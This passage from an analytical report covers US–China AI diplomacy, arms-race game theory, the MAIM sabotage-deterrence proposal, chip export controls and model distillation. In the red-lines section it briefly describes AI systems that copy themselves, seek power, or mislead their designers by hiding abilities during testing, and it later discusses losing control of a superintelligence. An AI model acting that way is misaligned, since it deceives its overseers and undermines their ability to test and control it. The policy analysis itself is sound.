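Weak institutions help to explain why the channel did not outlast the Biden administration, but not what happened in the six months after Geneva, when the same officials were still in their posts. The two governments had little to offer each other. China wanted relief from the chip controls, and the United States refused to loosen them in exchange for promises about safety. By August the American election was ten weeks away, and Beijing had good reason to wait for the result. After Donald Trump won, Sullivan advised the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but he told the Los Angeles Times that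 the team took a more laissez-faire view and did not seem interested.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments agreed more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 110 countries, including China, had sponsored it. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

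Neither resolution was binding, and both dealt only with civilian AI. The Chinese text also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing could present as a criticism of the chip controls and Washington could support without changing them. Bloomberg described the two efforts as a contest to write the rules and win over developing countries. Each government gave up little in that contest by sponsoring the other's resolution, and opposing it would have offended the countries both were courting.

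### The scientists' red lines

Private experts were freer than officials to be specific. Diplomats call talks between governments track 1 and talks between private experts track 2. Private experts cannot commit their countries, but they can try out ideas that an official could not raise without appearing to offer a concession. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing ran a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Another group met in Thailand at about the same time as the Geneva talks and went into more depth than the officials did, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

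In October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety brought together leading Western and Chinese computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked for red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them.

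They wrote five such lines in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Fifth, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines. Without that rule, tests for the first four would be unreliable, because a system might hide its abilities during testing.

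At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to enforcement. They proposed that states agree on emergency preparations, including incident reporting and the registration of powerful models. Developers would have to show that their models stayed within the red lines, and governments would fund research into ways to check one another's claims.

Some of these red lines ban abilities rather than actions, so a developer can cross one before anyone is harmed. This makes them useful as early warnings but hard to keep. In 2024, the line on cyberattacks described a future danger. By July 2026, tests of Kimi K3 suggested that an open-weight model was approaching that line, but no government had made the red lines law, so Moonshot had no obligation to withhold the weights.

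### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after the American election. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the Chinese summary made the same point, so the commitment rests on two matching readouts rather than a joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this commitment the most significant result of talks that otherwise had modest outcomes.

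The commitment matched what both countries already did. The Biden administration had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's leaders have always kept tight control of their arsenal, and China had argued at the United Nations in 2021 that weapons should stay under human control. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

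In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the gain from cheating, *G*, was close to zero, because a leader who let a machine decide on a launch would be giving away his own power. The right side of their inequality, *λG* − *k*, is then negative, so the state complies even if the chance of detection, *τ*, is zero. The gain may be larger for a state that fears a surprise attack on its leadership. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow was lost, but humans still made the final decision.

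The negotiation was difficult even though the agreement required little military sacrifice. According to Mint, it took more than a year. Russia, a partner of China, had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to depart from Russia's position to agree with the United States. If Mint's account is right, work on the nuclear sentence began well before the May talks in Geneva, which were at most one stage in the negotiation.

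China's earlier refusals also show how much the narrow wording of the Lima sentence mattered. In September 2024, China declined to endorse a document on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. That document called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

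The two texts differ greatly. Warning systems and decision-support software, which analyses data and recommends a response, both inform a decision. Under the Lima wording, an AI system could interpret satellite images, conclude that missiles were on their way and present the president with a single recommended reply. The president would still decide, perhaps within minutes and with no independent evidence. The Los Angeles Times therefore overstates the result when it describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

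In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. Human control worked because he had reasons to doubt the system that did not come from the system itself, including that a real attack would probably involve far more than five missiles. False alarms may become more dangerous for China, which is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming ones land, according to the Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants more detailed rules on its use.

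The leaders also did not define human control or provide any way to check it. Inspecting nuclear command software would have involved a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, but the two sides could do without inspection because neither wanted to break the promise. They would need inspection for a limit on something either government did want, such as faster analysis of warning data. On military AI in general, the two leaders agreed only that it should be developed prudently and responsibly.

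Sullivan presented the sentence as a foundation for further work on nuclear and AI risks, but admitted he had no assurance that Trump would build on it. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. By then Chinese researchers were less inclined to call the dangers theoretical. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that a co-founder of Anthropic found the lab's results similar to his company's. Center also thinks China has become more confident because it has capable models of its own. In mid-2026 the Lima sentence was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to the Asia Society. That November, Trump and Xi discussed human control again, this time over military decisions more broadly.

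## 2025: the race argument and when restraint is rational

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

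Both sides of the argument about racing could cite R1. People who wanted the United States to go faster took it as proof that China was close behind. But R1 also suggested that going faster might not gain the United States much of a lead, since a Chinese company had nearly caught up within months and then published the weights. China promotes open-source AI on the grounds that wide access will spread the benefits, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

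### From Paris to Busan

France hosted the next AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February and named it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He offered to work with partners but not with authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, took this as an indirect reference to China.

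China signed the final declaration along with 60 other countries and regional blocs, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment.

The declaration hardly touched on dangerous models, so the British and American refusal to sign it mattered less for safety than it might appear. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that signatories pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach. Their few concrete measures included a public-interest AI platform and a network of observatories to study jobs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the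 AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became CAISI.

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with the claim that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. Its three signatories wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. They proposed to cut regulation, build data centres and export American technology. On the plan's official page, the government also promises to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". The plan includes safety measures, such as tests of frontier models for national security risks and preparation for AI incidents. But its introduction presents the prize as market share and influence over standards, and never mentions machines far more capable than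 people.

Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China released its own 13-point plan. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes AI as an "international public good" and calls for the removal of technology barriers, which would include American chip controls. Point 10, on safety, calls for risk testing, shared information and emergency responses to AI threats, but sets no threshold, deadline or penalty. Point 12 suggests that countries recognise one another's safety assessments.

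The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found "starkly contrasting visions" in the American and Chinese plans. They differed most over who should make the rules. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, while a heading in the American plan reads "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". On safety, both governments wanted to test advanced models and prepare for emergencies, though Washington listed these mainly as tasks for its own agencies and Beijing listed them as tasks for the international community.

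Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, for the first time in Trump's second term. They agreed on the tariff truce, and China suspended its new export controls on rare earth minerals for a year. Trump said they had discussed chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced ones. The Chinese readout listed AI among possible areas of cooperation, along with money laundering and infectious diseases, but the two leaders arranged no talks on AI risk.

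### The case for racing and the danger to the winner

The strongest case for racing is defensive. It concerns superintelligence in the older sense of AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, not the Trump administration's "super intelligence", which covers AI in general. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owners a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". No government that puts its survival first can leave such an advantage to a rival, and none can be sure that a rival has stopped pursuing it. If the United States alone held back, the danger would remain, because China might build the same system with fewer precautions. A country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time for testing. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises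 Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose such a race but illustrate why a government might join one. Suppose Washington believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build one, and that Chinese dominance would be just as bad as losing control. Building is then the less dangerous choice. But this calculation treats China's decision as fixed. If American restraint lowered the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, holding back would be less dangerous.

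Their main argument starts from the premises of people who want to race. If superintelligence could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it was finished. They might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping to keep the conflict small. Better secrecy could stop foreign spies from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also give their governments more reason to use force.

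The winner might also lose control of what it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Sudden improvement would also leave engineers the least time to test their controls. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a company or a few officials enormous power over their own country, which could end the democracy that Americans entered the race to protect.

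This is a strong answer to Aschenbrenner, because the more decisive the advantage, the more dangerous it is to pursue. It has less force against the White House's plan, because a country can compete for customers and standards without trying to build a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman don't object to a general technological lead. But the two races are hard to separate in practice, because the same companies train ever more capable models for ordinary customers.

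### A race in numbers

Even if winning the race is dangerous, whether restraint is rational depends on how large the danger is and what each state believes the other will do. A simple game illustrates both factors.

Two states each choose to race or to hold back. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and joint restraint is worth 7 to each. A catastrophe is worth −20 to each. If either state races, a catastrophe follows with probability *q*. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each wins half the time. A state that races alone therefore expects 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*. The same arithmetic gives the other entries, which show the payoff to the state choosing the row.

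| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 7 | −20*q* |
| **Race** | 10 − 30*q* | 5 − 25*q* |

When *q* is below 0.1, racing is better whatever the rival does. For example, when *q* is 0.05, a state gets 8.5 from racing alone and 7 from joint restraint. If the rival races, it gets 3.75 from racing too and −1 from holding back. Both states therefore race and get 3.75 each, although both would prefer the 7 from joint restraint, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is worth little because each side would gain by breaking it even if it fully trusted the other.

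Above 10%, the game changes. At 15%, racing alone brings only 5.5, less than mutual restraint, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it does better to race, because racing brings 1.25 and holding back brings −3. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. In either, neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side needs to be assured that the other will hold back.

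Let *p* be a state's confidence that its rival is holding back. Restraint is the better choice when

7*p* − 20*q*(1 − *p*) ≥ (10 − 30*q*)*p* + (5 − 25*q*)(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to

*p* ≥ (5 − 5*q*) / (2 + 25*q*)

A state needs to be about 74% confident at *q* = 0.15 but only 37% confident at *q* = 0.3, so the two states need less verification when the race looks more dangerous.

The threshold depends heavily on the value of joint restraint. The 10% figure is the extra gain from winning alone, 3, divided by the gap in value between winning and catastrophe, 30. If joint restraint were worth 9, the threshold would fall to about 3%, and if it were worth only 4, it would rise to 20%. A government that expects large profits from the models a deal would forbid will value joint restraint less, so it will hold back only when the risk of catastrophe is higher.

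If a state thinks losing to its rival is as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold stays at 10%, but the confidence it needs rises to 89% at *q* = 0.15 and 64% at *q* = 0.3. In the game, a second racer also adds no danger. If a second racer doubled the chance of catastrophe, a state would do better to hold back above about 17%, even while its rival raced.

Leaders also act on their own estimates of *q*, which may differ. If Washington puts it at 5% and Beijing at 30%, Washington races, and once it does, Beijing does better to race too, even though it considers the race disastrous. Inspections would not help in that case. The two governments would first need to reach similar views of the risk. This makes exchanges between scientists and joint study of test results more important than they seem. The plans the two governments published in July 2025 gave little sign that either saw a danger large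 enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

The game takes *q* as given, but the racers' choices help determine it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams cut back on safety to win. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

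A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The researchers worked out how much safety each team would choose in equilibrium, depending on what it knew. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for three sets of values:

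| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In the first column, two bitter rivals who know nothing about either team's capabilities take full precautions. Each starts with an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety would raise that chance by half the size of the cut, but it would also add a risk of disaster equal to the cut in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. Once both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its advantage. If the advantage is only 0.2, the runner-up can threaten to overtake it by taking more risks, so the leader cuts its own safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A leader whose advantage is at least 1 can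 take full precautions. Close races are common enough to bring the average chance of disaster to 42%.

More information can also make teams safer. In the last column, where skill matters little and enmity is lower, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing more there. They also find that lower enmity always reduces the danger and that more teams usually increase it.

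Washington and Beijing cannot choose to stay ignorant of each other's progress, because companies advertise their scores and anyone can test an open-weight model. The bottom row is therefore the closest to their situation. R1's release was dangerous news under the model, because American companies learned from it that a rival was near. Qian asked how large a lead would be enough. Under the model, a lead is enough when the rival would no longer gain by abandoning its precautions to close the gap, but nobody knows how to measure a lead that way.

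The result does not count against verification, because the teams in the model know each other's capabilities but cannot make their own safety conditional on a rival's. The researchers say that agreements could take the teams out of the dangerous equilibrium. The lesson for two governments is to look for checks that confirm compliance while revealing as little as possible about progress. Coe and Vaynman's theory also supports such narrow inspections. The race model is very simple, however. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas real companies release a series of AI systems and can change course after an accident.

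### How much trust a moratorium needs

Katzke and Futerman believe that the two countries are already in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (Their text requires this reading of the table, although the printed order of the payoffs suggests the reverse.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least about 11% confident that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, and that two rational governments would have little reason to cheat.

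The 11% figure depends on illustrative payoffs in which a solitary victory is worth a fifth as much as joint restraint. This already assumes that victory is very dangerous, which people who favour racing would dispute. With the payoffs in the earlier game, the requirement rises to 74%. Imperfect verification can still be enough, but there is much less room for error.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects to any voluntary moratorium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that a moratorium would treat as warning signs. Without verification, they say, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They also expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by a threat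 of force.

As a partial answer, *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips could provide more evidence. Katzke and Futerman agree with Vaynman and her colleague that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they think superintelligence is different because its development would be separate from most civilian AI and no economy yet depends on it.

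That distinction is the weakest part of their case. Companies develop their most capable models for sale, and a data centre that trains a commercial model could also train a forbidden one. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. The example of Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that efficiency gains are already making capable models less dependent on large data centres. Their proposal therefore works best as a limit on the training runs that use the most compute, commercial or not, with a threshold that falls as methods improve.

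Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that states won't give up useful weapons out of goodwill. Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* relies instead on leaders being afraid of what they might build. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could move countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than the technical means of verification.

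### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues add the missing threat of force with a proposal they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI, or risks losing control of its AI, should expect its rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues say this situation already exists.

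After spying on a project, a rival would begin with covert sabotage, such as bribing or blackmailing an insider to tamper with the training data, or hacking the system so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and his co-authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and suggest that states improve their cyberattacks on AI projects to avoid it. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

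The threat of sabotage can make joint restraint rational even when the race itself looks fairly safe. At *q* = 0.05, racing alone was worth 8.5. If the rival has more than about an 18% chance of stopping the project before it produces either victory or catastrophe, leaving the racer with 0, the value of racing alone falls below 7 and joint restraint becomes an equilibrium. But this calculation leaves out retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. An attack on a data centre during such a crisis could have the same effect.

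Nuclear deterrence also requires less of the state making the threat, which promises to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, the state must strike first, relying on intelligence about a project that may be months from completion, and its leaders may hesitate until it is too late or act on a false report. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which helps hide sabotage. For the same reason, a government could mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

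MAIM would become unstable if projects became harder to sabotage, because a rival might feel pressure to attack while it still could. Cheaper or more dispersed training would make sabotage harder, and sabotage could not recall a model whose weights were already public. The proposal also contains a tension, because Hendrycks and his co-authors want companies to guard their weights against terrorists while their projects remain open to rival states' spies and saboteurs.

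They propose managing the standoff deliberately. They want governments to explain in advance which actions would lead to which responses, and to build data centres far from cities. They also want an understanding not to fortify the centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. AI systems would carry out inspections and report only whether a project was building a dangerous new model, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was merely serving customers. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope that fear of sabotage will push states to accept verification.

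These measures would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but they require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace. In April 2025, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, responded with a list of changes that MAIM would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. One condition is for both countries to share an understanding of what would provoke an attack. In 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly said which AI project it would not tolerate.

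## 2022–2026: chip export controls, model copying and espionage

The United States is using export controls to slow Chinese AI, a milder method than sabotage. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the controls, says they limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". But companies also train commercial models on the same chips, so the controls restrain the whole Chinese AI industry.

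### From the first rules to the H200

The 2022 rules covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for Chinese customers that calculated as fast as its best product, the H100, but had slower links. DeepSeek trained the base model of R1 on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on computing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to catch chips that reached China through other countries.

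The main measure in the rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips with a TPP above 4,800 need a licence, and lower limits apply to chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under these limits.

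| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal without a licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again in July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Allowed under licence after a decision by Trump in December 2025 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Banned |

The Trump administration halted H20 sales on national security grounds and let them resume three months later, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the United States should withhold its three best products but sell China enough to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, according to Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*. Five months later Trump approved sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, to China. He also asked for a quarter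 of the revenue, which made it harder to present the remaining limits as purely about security.

Beijing did not take up the offer. In January 2026 Fortune reported that China had told its technology companies to pause their H200 orders. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In July an American trade official said very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

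### Renting chips abroad

An export licence controls chips that cross a border, so a Chinese developer can avoid it by renting chips abroad. For example, a Malaysian company lawfully imports Nvidia chips and installs them in a data centre. The developer logs in from Beijing, uploads its code and training data, and runs the chips for some weeks. It then downloads the finished weights and has the same model it would have trained at home. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes.

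After the H20 ban of April 2025, Chinese technology companies increasingly trained models in leased data centres abroad, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify (summarised in The Standard's *Chinas tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips*). DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

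The Biden administration had tried to limit the number of chips in third countries with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule gave close allies almost unrestricted access, gave China none, and set national caps for dozens of countries in between, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains. Many of those countries objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The decision left the rental route open for another 18 months.

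### The rule of 16 November 2026

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS issued a rule on remote access. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The requirement can apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such a customer. Centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

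Suppliers must find out who the customers are. If a data centre will not provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt if they report their shipments and recipients monthly. A separate exemption lets Chinese companies rent chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos customers see.

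Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, a typical figure, 750 H100s could do all the computing behind Kimi K2 Thinking in about five and a half months, but would need 37 years for Grok 3. The rule should therefore hinder the development of new models on the largest scale much more than it hinders a patient company from training a model like the one Moonshot built in 2025. A developer could also rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites for separate experiments, although BIS adds the sites together if they share work.

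China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Chen Hong of East China Normal University argued that the exemption for American companies revealed a commercial motive, and that the rule came from a power struggle in Washington. His second point has some support. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about delays at Lutnick's department.

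### Megaspeed and the allegations around Nvidia

Many of those complaints concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

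In November 2026 newspapers reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him and whom some American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The attorney general said that day that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, and CNN reported that intelligence officials disagreed about how strong the evidence of spying was, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Singapore investigated her and found too little evidence to prosecute her for espionage, according to Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls*. Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he knew nothing of the allegations, and Nvidia's board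 said it had found no sign of harm to company secrets or national security.

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. Trump, citing the attorney general, said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). On the same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. In the listing, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed says it obeys American export law, and the criminal investigation continues.

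The Information reported that Alice Huang's ties to Nvidia's chief executive had contributed to at least $7.5 billion of chip sales to China, which conflicts with Megaspeed's denials. The focus on her ties has drawn attention away from a weakness in the export controls. Until 19 November, the controls applied only to shipments, so a company could have served Chinese customers from Malaysia without smuggling anything. Even if Chinese developers were using every chip, investigators who traced each one to its rack might have found no breach.

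### Copying and theft of models

A developer that is short of chips can also learn from a competitor's finished model. In distillation, it sends many questions to the stronger model (the teacher), collects the answers and trains its own model (the student) on them. If *x* is a question and *y* the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to raise the sum of log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p* is the probability that the student would give that answer. The student therefore does not have to discover good answers by trial and error.

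DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 measured the benefit of training one model on another's output. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. That model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics contest, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that learned by trial and error. Nobody objected to this use of R1 because DeepSeek owned it.

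In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. In April the White House made a similar charge of "industrial-scale" distillation, which Beijing called groundless. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot check its account records. But if the count is correct, there were 20 times as many exchanges as examples in DeepSeek's experiment, which would be enough to make a real difference to a model.

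But distillation cannot replace chips. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2. A company still needs a strong base model to make much use of a rival model's answers, and it can copy only abilities that the rival has already released. Copying therefore shortens the American lead without eliminating it. It may also leave out safeguards, because training a model only on helpful answers gives it no examples of refusals.

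Washington also complains of outright theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. A judge later dismissed the economic espionage charges, a decision the Justice Department is appealing, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up and four other Chinese companies, including the investment firm MiraclePlus, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* that MiraclePlus denied investing in the start-up.

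That month the US government also ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry replied to both measures in one statement, quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry credited the progress of China's AI industry to research and investment, demanded that Washington lift the restrictions, and asked it to "make good use" of the new AI dialogue.

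In June 2026 a suspension barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A restriction like this acts much faster than a chip control, because a company can close accounts in hours and reopen them just as quickly. It also shuts out citizens of allied countries. It works only while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so Chinese companies that publish their weights could not cut off Americans this way.

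### Whether a lead makes anyone safer

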